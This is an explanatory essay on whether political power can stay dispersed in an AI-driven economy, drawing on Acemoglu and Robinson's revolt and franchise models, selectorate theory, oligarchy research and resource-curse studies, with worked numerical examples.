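# Can political power stay dispersed when AI does most of the production?

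## Why citizens have weight in a democracy, and what AI could change

In a democracy, every adult citizen has one equal vote. Citizens also have influence because the government depends on them to work, pay taxes, and carry out orders in the army and civil service. AI-driven production, meaning an economy in which AI systems and the machines they run create most of the output, could weaken this second kind of influence even if citizens keep their equal votes. No country has such an economy yet, and writers on the subject disagree about whether power in one would pass to the owners of the AI or could stay spread widely enough for ordinary citizens to have influence.

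### Formal power, effective power and political equality

Formal political power is the power the law grants a person, such as a vote. Effective political power is the ability to change what a government decides. A person can have much more of one than the other.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) make a similar distinction in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy. Political institutions allocate what they call de jure power. When they wrote, for example, the Labour Party could choose British policy because voters had put it in office. De facto power, in their account, comes from what a group can do to others by force. In their example, two people in a place without law want the same piece of fruit, and the stronger one gets it. Actual power combines both kinds. Effective power, as used here, is broader than force because it also includes money, strikes and persuasion.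 Acemoglu and Robinson call one person, one vote "far from perfect political equality", because people with economic resources can also lobby, bribe and persuade.

In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1971) gave an influential account of political equality. He wrote that a democracy keeps responding to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals". Citizens must be able to form preferences, express them, and have the government weigh them equally, whatever their content and whoever holds them. Suppose a cleaner and a party donor both write to a minister about a hospital closure. They want opposite things, so one of them will lose. Equal consideration requires only that the minister give the donor's letter no extra weight because a donor wrote it. Dahl treated this as an ideal, and used the word "polyarchy" for the real systems that come closest to it.

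Democracy requires more than voting. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, set out five tests for a democratic process: members can make their views known, their votes count equally, they can learn about the options, they control the agenda, and nearly all adults have these rights. To show why the agenda matters, he imagined an association in which everyone votes freely, but only on proposals from a committee of the largest property holders. The committee can avoid losing a vote by withholding any proposal that would hurt it.

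Dahl also wrote about "political resources", the things people use to influence one another, which include money, weapons, information, organisation, social standing and votes. A democracy distributes votes equally, but almost none of the others. Dahl thought market economies had done democracy a lot of good but had made these other resources more unequal.

### Where citizens' weight comes from, and what AI could replace

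In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the second is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

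AI cannot replace the vote, because the law grants the vote and only a change in the law or a refusal to obey the law can take it away. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents, relies on humans keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote gives citizens more power in some settings than in others. In *Polyarchy*, Dahl gives the example of the Soviet Union, which had universal suffrage but almost no room for opposition.

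Of the things that give citizens weight, AI threatens their work most directly. In an interview with Global Dialogue, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven gave the example of nannies and maids. If they stay home, the lawyers and managers who employ them may have to stay home too, and the disruption spreads. Piven calls this "interdependent" power, and even people with no money and few connections have it. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023, after almost five months on strike, and how US dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups won because the studios and the ports still needed them. A strike would cost an employer very little if machines could do the strikers' work just as cheaply.

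It is uncertain how far AI would replace human workers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) collects studies of industrial robots with mixed results. Robots reduced jobs and wages in the US areas most exposed to them. In Germany they displaced factory workers, but growth in service jobs offset the losses. In Japan, cheaper robots raised employment because firms expanded. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may come to do nearly all cognitive work, including the work people would have moved to. Even then, people may prefer human teachers and psychologists, or insist on humans in medicine and politics.

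Taxes also give citizens weight, though less visibly. Few citizens threaten to stop paying, but a government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to want a large, productive and employed population. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in the US in 2024, and at 46% in the UK. A government could replace that money by taxing AI companies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that such a government would lose much of its incentive to look after its people, and compares it to states that depend on oil revenue. The companies would gain the weight that workers had lost, and they could use it more easily than workers could, since capital can move abroad when taxes rise.

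Armies need recruits, and a state that must ask people to risk their lives has reason to offer them something in return. Soldiers and officials also have a more direct kind of weight because they can refuse orders. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs clerks to stop the count and police to clear the streets. Drones, automated surveillance and software that handles permits or benefits could each reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, though not to zero as long as humans build, repair and command the machines. This is probably the hardest of the changes to forecast, and it matters a great deal because refusal by soldiers and officials protects the vote itself.

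Citizens also have weight because they buy things. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so firms have to make things that people want, and a boycott can hurt them. AI could weaken this influence by taking away people's wages, rather than by replacing them as shoppers. People without wages buy less, and firms turn to whoever has the money. If citizens received enough income from another source, most of this weight could survive.

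### Labour share and capital share

National income divides roughly into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software.

Imagine a town of 100 adults, all of whom work. Ten of them also own all the machines. The town earns $10 million a year, of which $6 million goes to wages (a labour share of 60%) and $4 million to the machines' owners (a capital share of 40%). Everyone earns a wage of $60,000, and each owner gets another $400,000.

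Now the owners install AI. The town's income doubles to $20 million, while wages stay at $6 million. The labour share falls to 30%, though no worker is poorer. Each owner now receives $1.4 million on top of a wage, so an owner's total income rises from under eight times a worker's to over twenty-four times.

If all 100 adults had owned equal parts of the machines, the labour share would have fallen by as much, and each would have ended up with $200,000. A falling labour share therefore makes people unequal only to the extent that ownership is unequal. But it makes their work less important either way, so a town of equal owners would still have lost the power that striking gave them.

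### Income, ownership and control

The farmers in Dahl's account of early American democracy lived off their land, owned it and decided what to do with it. He thought an economy of such people helped democracy, partly because it gave political leaders little access to its resources. Unlike these farms, a modern company divides income, ownership and control among different people.

Suppose an AI company has 100 shares. The founder holds ten, which carry votes on the directors and on major decisions. Members of the public hold the other ninety, which carry no vote. The company also sends every resident of its home city $500 a year.

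A resident who receives cheques from the company has an income, but she owns no part of the company, has no say in how it is run, and cannot object if the cheques stop. Members of the public who hold shares do have ownership, which gives them a claim on part of the profits and a share they can sell. Together they own 90% of the company but have no control over it. The founder, who owns the other 10%, makes all the decisions, including how powerful a model to build, whom to sell it to and whether to keep sending the cheques.

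Proposals to share the gains from AI differ in whether they give people income, ownership or control. A citizen dividend, an equal cash payment to everyone from a public fund or a tax, provides income. A public wealth fund, a pool of shares or other assets held for all citizens, adds collective ownership, but whoever runs the fund and votes its shares has control. Income without control also raises a commitment problem, because it is hard to believe a promise from someone who will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

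### Oligarchy and elite capture

Oligarchy is rule, or decisive influence over rule, by a small group whose power rests on wealth. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who has done most to revive the term, defined it in his 2011 book as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors" (quoted in La Vie des idées' *Billionaires Oligarchy within*). Oligarchs once defended their wealth with castles and private armies. After modern states began to protect property, they mostly used lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes down.

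Winters distinguishes oligarchs from elites by the source of their power. Martin Luther King had far more power than an ordinary citizen, Winters told FORO in *Beyond Elites* (2025), but it came from the admiration of millions of people, who could withdraw it. An oligarch's power comes from a fortune, which nobody votes for. The fortune has to be large enough to carry political power, so owning a house or a small shop doesn't make someone an oligarch. In *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, published by In These Times, Winters also counts people who command great wealth that belongs to others, which would include the founder with ten voting shares.

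Winters and Page (2009), in *Oligarchy in the United States?*, argue that oligarchy and democracy can exist side by side. In their account, the very rich can prevail without holding office, conspiring or even taking much part in politics. This influence is limited in scope, because oligarchs agree on protecting fortunes but disagree about abortion and immigration as much as anyone else does.

Winters's main historical case, in The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011), is the US income tax. From 1913 the tax applied only to about the top 1% of earners, and the highest rate jumped from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. The rich hired lawyers, lobbied, and in many cases stopped filing. By 1921 people with incomes above $1 million were filing at a tenth of the 1916 rate, though some of that drop must reflect the recession of 1920–21, when many top incomes fell, rather than defiance.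 Congress cut their taxes three times in the next five years and moved much of the burden to the merely well-off, who were far more numerous and had plenty of education and political skill. Winters's own figures also show that the rich do not always win. In 1955, after a depression, a world war and the growth of the welfare state, the richest 0.1% of families had real incomes 20% below their level of 1915–20.

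Elite capture is a broader term, meaning that a small group controls an institution and uses it for its own ends, whatever the institution's stated purpose. The group may be rich, but it could also be a party, an army or a profession. If the managers of a public wealth fund steered its money to their political allies, that would be elite capture, even if every citizen still owned an equal share of the fund. Elite capture can also happen to a whole political system. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a "captured democracy", in which the elite responds to wider voting rights by investing more in its other sources of power, so that economic policy still favours the elite even though elections continue.

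### Two opposed claims about AI

The concentration claim is that AI will gather power in a few hands. As AI takes over work, the labour share falls, and the income goes instead to the few owners of models, chips and data centres. They use some of it to influence politics, and use that influence to protect the income. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy, and a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. Meanwhile the government needs its citizens less, for the reasons above. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might live well on dividends or benefits while their share of economic decisions shrank towards nothing. They also worry that even the owners could end up handing the important decisions to AI systems.

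People who argue that AI could disperse political power start from the price of expertise. Much of what the rich buy in politics is skilled labour, especially the lawyers and accountants in what Winters calls the "Wealth Defense Industry". If AI makes good advice nearly free, a tenant can contest an eviction, a residents' group can analyse a city budget, and three people can start a firm that once needed thirty. Organising might also get easier, and Winters sees the need to organise constantly as the main disadvantage the many have against the rich. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) raises the possibility of giving citizens a much larger role in making policy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) offers some evidence for the economic half of the argument, reporting that less experienced and lower-skilled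 workers improved most when they used AI, while highly skilled workers gained little.

A lot depends on how competitive the AI market is. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) sketches two outcomes. In the first, many small providers compete, helped by open-source models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, would help in the same way. In the second, a few companies with a lead in data and large models buy up their rivals and take most of the profit.

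Both claims could be partly true. The review that found the largest improvements among less skilled workers also cites evidence that, among US firms, the growth from investing in AI went mainly to the larger ones. A clerk may do much better work with AI and receive none of the proceeds. Those who expect power to disperse can answer that the clerk can now leave and compete with the firm, but others can reply that everyone else can get the same expertise cheaply, so it gives the clerk no bargaining power. Wide access may also make powerful systems harder to monitor and govern, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

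## Models of why the powerful share power

Most democracies began when a ruling minority gave other people the vote. In one of the most influential models of why a minority would do that, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, the minority shares power because it fears a revolt. They built the model to explain events such as the British voting reforms of the nineteenth century. Writers on AI use it because automation could change how much rebels could seize, how much workers already have, and how likely a revolt is to succeed.

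### When a revolt would pay

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, imagine a society in which a rich elite controls the government and a larger group of poorer citizens has no vote. The elite would like to pay no tax, but the citizens outnumber the elite and can overthrow it, then divide up whatever the fighting has not destroyed. The citizens gain from a revolution if the elite's share of national income is larger than the fraction of the economy that the revolution would destroy. The elite anticipates this, so it sets a tax just high enough to prevent a revolution.

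In this version a revolution always succeeds. Policing makes more sense in a model where revolts can fail, so it helps to add a chance of success, p. Let Y be the economy's output and m the share of it that a revolt would destroy, and suppose that rebels who fail lose everything, including their wages. A revolt then pays when

p(1 − m)Y > what the majority now receives.

Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it in wages. A revolt has an 80% chance of success and would destroy half the economy. Revolting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 to the workers, less than the 60 they already earn, so the owners concede nothing.

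Now the owners automate, which doubles output to 200 and cuts wages to 20. A revolt is now worth 80 to the workers, so the owners have to transfer 60 to prevent it. Next, the owners install automated policing, which cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 5%. A revolt is then worth 5 to the workers, less than their wages of 20, so the owners no longer have to transfer anything.

| | Before automation | After automation | With automated policing |
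|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a revolt succeeds | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Value of a revolt to workers | 40 | 80 | 5 |
| Transfer from owners | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Workers end up with | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Owners end up with | 40 | 120 | 180 |

Lower wages alone therefore increase the pressure on owners to share, because workers have less to lose and more to gain from a revolt. In the middle column, workers end up better off than before automation. For power to concentrate, the threat from workers has to weaken as well. In this example it has to weaken a lot, because owners must keep paying something until the chance of a successful revolt falls to 20%. But automation gives owners a reason to spend money on lowering that chance. Before automation, better policing would have saved them nothing, since they were conceding nothing. Afterwards it could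 save them up to 60 a year.

The result also depends on what happens to rebels who fail. If they kept their wages, a revolt with a 5% chance of success would be worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. That is 4 more than the 20 they get by staying at home, so the owners would still have to pay them 4. To avoid this payment, the owners need policing that both makes revolts likely to fail and leaves failed rebels worse off, for example by identifying everyone who took part.

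A revolt's chance of success depends heavily on whether people can organise it. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that a revolution benefits citizens whether or not they joined it, so each would rather let the others take the risk. Successful movements have often overcome this problem by rewarding participants, as the Viet Minh did when they gave land to peasants who cooperated.

Some evidence suggests that AI can make organising harder. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research by Beraja and colleagues on local governments in China that responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and then had less unrest. These were protests in an authoritarian state, far short of revolution, but the effect is consistent with the example. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, makes a more speculative argument about media. People will join a risky protest only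 if they expect others to join, and a crowded square or a national broadcast lets everyone see that others are seeing the same thing. Personalised feeds do not, so a million people could share a grievance without knowing that others have it. Ova concedes that most evidence on phones and social media points the other way. Social media increased protest in Russia, and mobile coverage increased it in Africa during downturns. It is still unclear whether AI would make revolts harder to organise outside a police state.

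### Why the vote, rather than a promise

None of this explains why an elite would give up power. If it has to pay citizens not to revolt, it could do so and keep ruling.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, answer that threats come and go. Suppose the workers in the automated economy above can organise a serious revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a war or a depression. In that year the owners offer them 60 on top of their wages of 20. The workers know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so accepting would leave them with an average of 26 a year (20 plus a tenth of 60), while a revolt would give them an expected 80 a year from then on. The owners can promise to keep paying, but they would have no reason to keep the promise in a quiet year. Giving workers the vote solves this commitment problem by handing the decision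 about taxes to people who want the payments to continue.

Workers are less likely to get the vote if they can threaten revolt more often. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, they could expect an average of 74 a year without the vote, and a slightly larger payment would satisfy them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state. Ova notes that Bismarck introduced social insurance during the 1880s to outbid the socialists, while also banning their party. By the same logic, a public that could never pose a threat would get neither the vote nor the payments.

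The history fits the model fairly well. When Prime Minister Earl Grey presented his electoral reform to the British Parliament in 1831, he said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson). Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for part of that. In a statistical study cited by Ova, Aidt and Jensen found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 were associated with signs of a revolutionary threat.

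But fear of revolution does not explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson say their account fits men's gaining the vote better than women's, which they link to changing gender roles as women entered the workforce.

An elite can also take the vote back. Democracy is permanent in the 2000 model, but *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows for coups. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the elite a motive to overthrow it, and the motive is greatest where incomes are most unequal. The commitment problem now lies with voters, who could promise to keep taxes low but would have an incentive to raise them once the danger of a coup had passed.

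High inequality also gives an elite more reason to refuse citizens the vote in the first place. Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to arise most easily at middling levels of inequality. In a fairly equal country, such as Singapore, citizens have less to gain from a revolt. In a very unequal one, such as South Africa before 1994, they have plenty to gain, but the elite has so much to lose that it chooses repression. The automated economy in the example is also very unequal, since owners receive 90% of its income before any transfer.

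Whether the powerful share power also depends on the kind of wealth they hold. Acemoglu and Robinson expect industrialists to accept democracy more readily than landowners do, because land is easier to tax and unrest does more damage to a factory, which needs its workers to cooperate. Owners of AI would resemble both groups. Like industrialists, they can move some of their profits to where they can't be taxed, so democracy threatens them less than it threatens landowners. But if their data centres could run through months of unrest, they would, like landowners, lose less than industrialists by using force to resist democracy.

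### Strikes

Revolts are rare, and workers have more often used strikes. The same example shows how automation can weaken them.

In the economy before automation, output is 100 and wages are 60. If nobody can produce anything without workers, a full strike cuts output to zero. Workers lose their 60 and owners lose their entire income of 40, so the owners have good reason to negotiate.

Now suppose that machines can do everything the workers do, at the same cost. Workers in the automated economy earn 20, and they add 20 to output because a machine could replace them for the same money. If they all strike, output falls from 200 to 180, but the owners also save 20 in wages. The owners are left with 180 whether or not there is a strike, so they can wait it out indefinitely.

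Strikes can be powerful even when labour's share of income is low. Workers who earned only 10% of national income could still stop all production if no machine could do their jobs, and a strike would cost the owners the full 180. A mostly automated economy might well have a few groups like this, such as the technicians who keep the power on. They would have great leverage, but the rest of the public would not share it, and owners could afford to pay such a small group very well.

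Carvalho argues that if a few AI companies supplied most of the world's cognitive work, they could cut off a country's access, much like a national strike, or ruin a firm they disliked. They would lose this power if good models were cheap enough for anyone to run.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

The citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model threaten the government from outside. A ruler also depends on people inside the government, and selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, focuses on how many there are. The selectorate is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a military regime, the winning coalition might be a few dozen officers, and in a democracy it is roughly enough voters to win an election.

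Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in office. That is $1 million each for 1,000 supporters, which buys a lot of loyalty, but only $100 each for ten million, which buys almost none. A ruler who needs ten million supporters does better to spend the money on roads, hospitals and courts, because millions of people can benefit from the same hospital. The theory can explain why democracies tend to provide better public services without assuming that their leaders are better people. It also explains why small coalitions can be so obedient. If thousands of others could do an officer's job, he knows that the ruler can replace him.

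Automation could reduce the number of people a ruler has to keep happy, since drones and surveillance software can replace some soldiers and police. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made this point more broadly in a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She argued that launching a coup, invading a country or running a company like Amazon currently requires the cooperation of many people, which limits how extreme the project can be, and she expects AI to remove this limit.

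In a democracy the law sets how many votes a leader needs, so replacing soldiers and officials with machines would not directly change the size of the coalition. The danger is that a leader who had lost an election could stay in office without that coalition's support.

### How AI could remove the need to share

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone defeating them. Firms give more work and decisions to AI because it is faster and isn't subject to minimum wages, safety rules or payroll taxes. Firms that hold back lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI even more attractive. The companies that profit then spend some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion. The government comes to depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages, which weakens its incentive to look after its citizens,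 as in oil states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this problem "the intelligence curse" in 2025.

This informal argument depends on the historical claim that states have looked after people largely because they needed them. It also needs an explanation for why nobody revolts, since people in the worked example lose their wages while output soars and so have more reason to revolt than ever. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would give states far more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to coordinate. Without some obstacle of this kind, lost jobs should lead to larger transfers.

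Carvalho connects the argument to the 2000 model. European elites gave up wealth and power because unrest endangered their lives and stopped their factories, and AI could reduce both dangers. Carvalho describes a worst case, not a forecast, in which a family converts its car factory to make robots and uses them to grow its food and run its household. The family would then need neither workers nor customers, and the government, with few sales or wages to tax, would struggle to pay for a basic income.

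Most owners are nowhere near that position, and they still need people to sell to. A company that makes millions of cars will lose sales if its customers lose their wages to AI, so it might support a basic income out of self-interest. But an owner gains from this only if others pay most of the tax, or if selling more goods makes each one much cheaper to produce. Otherwise, an owner who pays $100 in tax so that a customer can buy $100 worth of goods, which cost $60 to make, is $60 worse off. Owners could also easily disagree about how large the basic income should be, since a company that sells cheap food can manage as long as people have a little money, while one that sells holidays needs a middle class. And a basic income of this kind would still give people no control.

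Hadshar's scenario is about control. When Qureshi objected that Americans would never let anyone take away votes that earlier generations had fought for, Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep their votes. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates using biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits. Voters are getting richer and are mostly content, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, what to invest in, and what information people see. All of this could happen without a coup, though she thinks deliberate power grabs are likely too.

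Some of this would be familiar politics taken to an extreme, since parties already choose candidates and donors already have influence. Hadshar thinks the new element would be how easily money could turn into labour. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the work and organise them, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. An owner of AI could pay for more computing power and run more copies. The wealthy could turn money into the ability to get things done much faster than they can now, and that would bring them more wealth.

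Qureshi also asked why such an arrangement would last, when the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany did not. Hadshar answered that rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a single dominant power would have no rivals. She added that AI systems might be able to enforce agreements permanently, though she was unsure whether this will be technically possible. If it is, it would undercut the reason for granting the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because owners could make a believable promise to pay citizens a dividend forever without giving them any political power.

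### Why power might stay shared

These accounts all assume that human work loses most of its value, that the owners act more or less together, that political institutions weaken once the conditions that produced them are gone, and that citizens do not stop the process in time. There are reasons to doubt each assumption.

Economists who doubt that human work will lose its value often appeal to comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook ten meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The robot is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for every meal it cooks, while a person gives up only a fifth of a report. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense for them to write and for people to cook.

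Comparative advantage means that people would still have something useful to do, but it does not guarantee them a decent wage. If anyone can rent another robot for $2 an hour and it cooks ten meals in that time, nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents a meal, which is $1 an hour for someone who cooks five. Carvalho adds that people who have to compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills and so become less productive even at the things they were relatively good at. Cooks would also gain nothing by striking if robots could replace them at the same cost. People could therefore keep their jobs, as the argument from comparative advantage implies, and still lose their political influence. The argument is stronger for jobs in which customers insist on a human being, because a machine cannot replace the worker at any price.

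The premise that owners act together is partly a simplification. Acemoglu and Robinson give every member of the elite the same interests so that they can treat the group as one player. They also describe a rival theory, in which one faction of the elite extended the vote to win supporters against another. They accept that this contributed, but think the threat of revolution was the major factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. An AI company losing to a larger rival might seek public support in the same way, if votes could still hurt the rival.

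Rich people also want protection from each other and from the government. Acemoglu and Robinson mention North and Weingast's argument that the seventeenth-century English Parliament served as a commitment to low taxes. An AI company that feared the seizure of its data centres would have similar reasons to want independent courts and a limited government. But such rules need not include everyone else. Britain had a powerful Parliament long before 1832, and until then fewer than 10% of its adults could vote.

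Courts, parties and elections can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson expect them to, because once a democracy exists people build parties and unions that they would lose if it fell, and because the majority gains more control over the army. Differences between rich countries suggest that institutions have an effect of their own. Ova compares the United States and Finland using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2019 the two countries had similar coefficients before taxes and benefits, 0.505 in the United States and 0.512 in Finland. After taxes and benefits, the American figure was 0.395 and the Finnish one 0.273. Ova warns that pensions and employment patterns partly explain why the figures before taxes and benefits are so close. Still, it seems unlikely that the gap after taxes and benefits exists because Finns are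 much more likely to revolt.

Hadshar could accept all of this, because the institutions survive in her scenario too, but she doubts that they would still decide anything important. A weakness in Acemoglu and Robinson's reasons for expecting democracy to last is that they rely on citizens who are willing and able to defend it, and on an army of people. If automation took away those means of defence, habit and law might hold for a while, but nobody knows for how long.

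In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a group that has power today and expects to lose it should use it to change institutions while it still can. Nineteenth-century workers did this when they demanded the vote rather than a pay rise. Citizens of today's democracies are in a better position, since they already have the vote and employers still need them. They could use their votes and bargaining power to secure ownership or control of AI before their work loses its value.

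*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AI reaches expert human level are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. It predicts that acting in time could be difficult because AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while legislatures and courts keep to their usual schedules. Hadshar told Qureshi that events may move so fast that people can follow them only with the help of AI systems, which the companies gaining power may control. But she said that if AI tools also made it easy for large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could become more powerful than ever.

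## What happened when states needed their citizens less

An oilfield employs few people and can earn a government so much that it barely needs to tax anyone. Political scientists have studied oil states for decades, along with towns that live on grants and royalties, to find out whether governments that depend less on their citizens also serve them worse. Oil states are probably the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI, and the phrase "intelligence curse" adapts the older "resource curse". But researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy, and AI income would differ from oil income in several ways.

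### Oil and democracy

A country that gets its income this way is usually called a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which foreigners pay the money, the state receives it directly, and only a few people do the work that earns it.

Ross tested whether oil wealth goes with less democracy, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each political system from 0 to 10 and measured exports of oil, gas and coal as a percentage of GDP. His model also allowed for non-fuel minerals, income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. The part of his estimate that matters here is:

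democracy score = 0.25 × (score five years earlier) − 0.035 × (fuel exports five years earlier, as % of GDP) + other factors

Kuwait's fuel exports were 46% of its GDP in 1995, so oil would lower its democracy score by about one and a half points. Exports of copper and other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. If anything, they were associated with slightly more democracy. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits mostly go to private owners rather than to the state.

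Oil also makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which offsets some of the damage. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 points over five years if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

These estimates come largely from comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil. One remedy is to compare each country with itself in other years, using what statisticians call fixed effects, so that permanent features such as location or colonial past can't produce the result. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he reported in a footnote.

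Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred their critique on that problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and concluded that there was no resource curse. Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. In their main model, which covers 163 countries, each extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with a rise of 0.055 points a year on a 100-point democracy scale. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. When resource income was higher, democracy tended to be lower in eight of them and higher in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

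Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil, because no country produced any before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person. Even where there was oil, governments often didn't get the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies, including the forerunners of Exxon and BP, kept most of the profits from oil in the developing world. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

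If oil harms democracy by enriching governments, the harm should appear only after that change. The table gives the chance of a country becoming a democracy in a given year. Oil producers here are countries with at least $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Oil producers democratised at about the same rate in both periods, while the rate elsewhere more than doubled, so oil producers missed most of a worldwide wave of democratisation. The contrast is sharper for countries with over $500 of oil income per person, where the annual chance of democratising after 1980 was 0.74%, against 3.51% elsewhere. Andersen and Ross therefore object to studying oil states on their own. A researcher who did so would see them growing slightly more democratic after the mid-1970s and might conclude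 that oil did no harm.

Andersen and Ross also found the change when they compared each country with itself over time, but its size depends heavily on the year they assume it began. In one of their models, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if they place the break in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they place it in 1984. They argue that nationalisation caused the break but say they cannot prove it without better data on when each country took control of its oil.

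I think Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether two centuries of data can be pooled.

Their explanation for the break is less certain. The end of the Cold War changed politics in many places at about the same time, and six of the eleven countries that were significant oil producers in 1960 are in the Middle East, where Western support for friendly monarchies may have mattered as much as the monarchs' new wealth. Latin America also doesn't fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

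The two sides are closer than they look, because the claim that has lasted is narrower than "oil hurts democracy". Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review of the research, Ross concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Andersen and Ross add that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

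### Whether paying tax makes citizens demand more

Oil money could protect a dictator by letting him buy off opponents, pay for a larger police force, or leave people untaxed so that they have less reason to ask how he spends it. Only the last depends on taxpayers having political influence. Ross found that countries raising more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and that controlling for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link with taxes faded within two or three years. Ross also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of government spending. Waterbury argued that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

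Comparing towns within one country allows a cleaner test, because hundreds of them share the same laws but happen to receive different amounts of money. In Brazil, the federal government gives each municipality a grant that jumps when its population crosses certain thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike, so a difference between them probably comes from the money. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) combined this comparison with federal audits of randomly chosen towns.

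A 10% larger grant raised the share of towns with some form of corruption by an estimated 4.7 percentage points, and the share with severe violations by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's opponents who held a degree fell by 2.7 points. Mayors with more money to spend were nonetheless 4 points more likely to win re-election.

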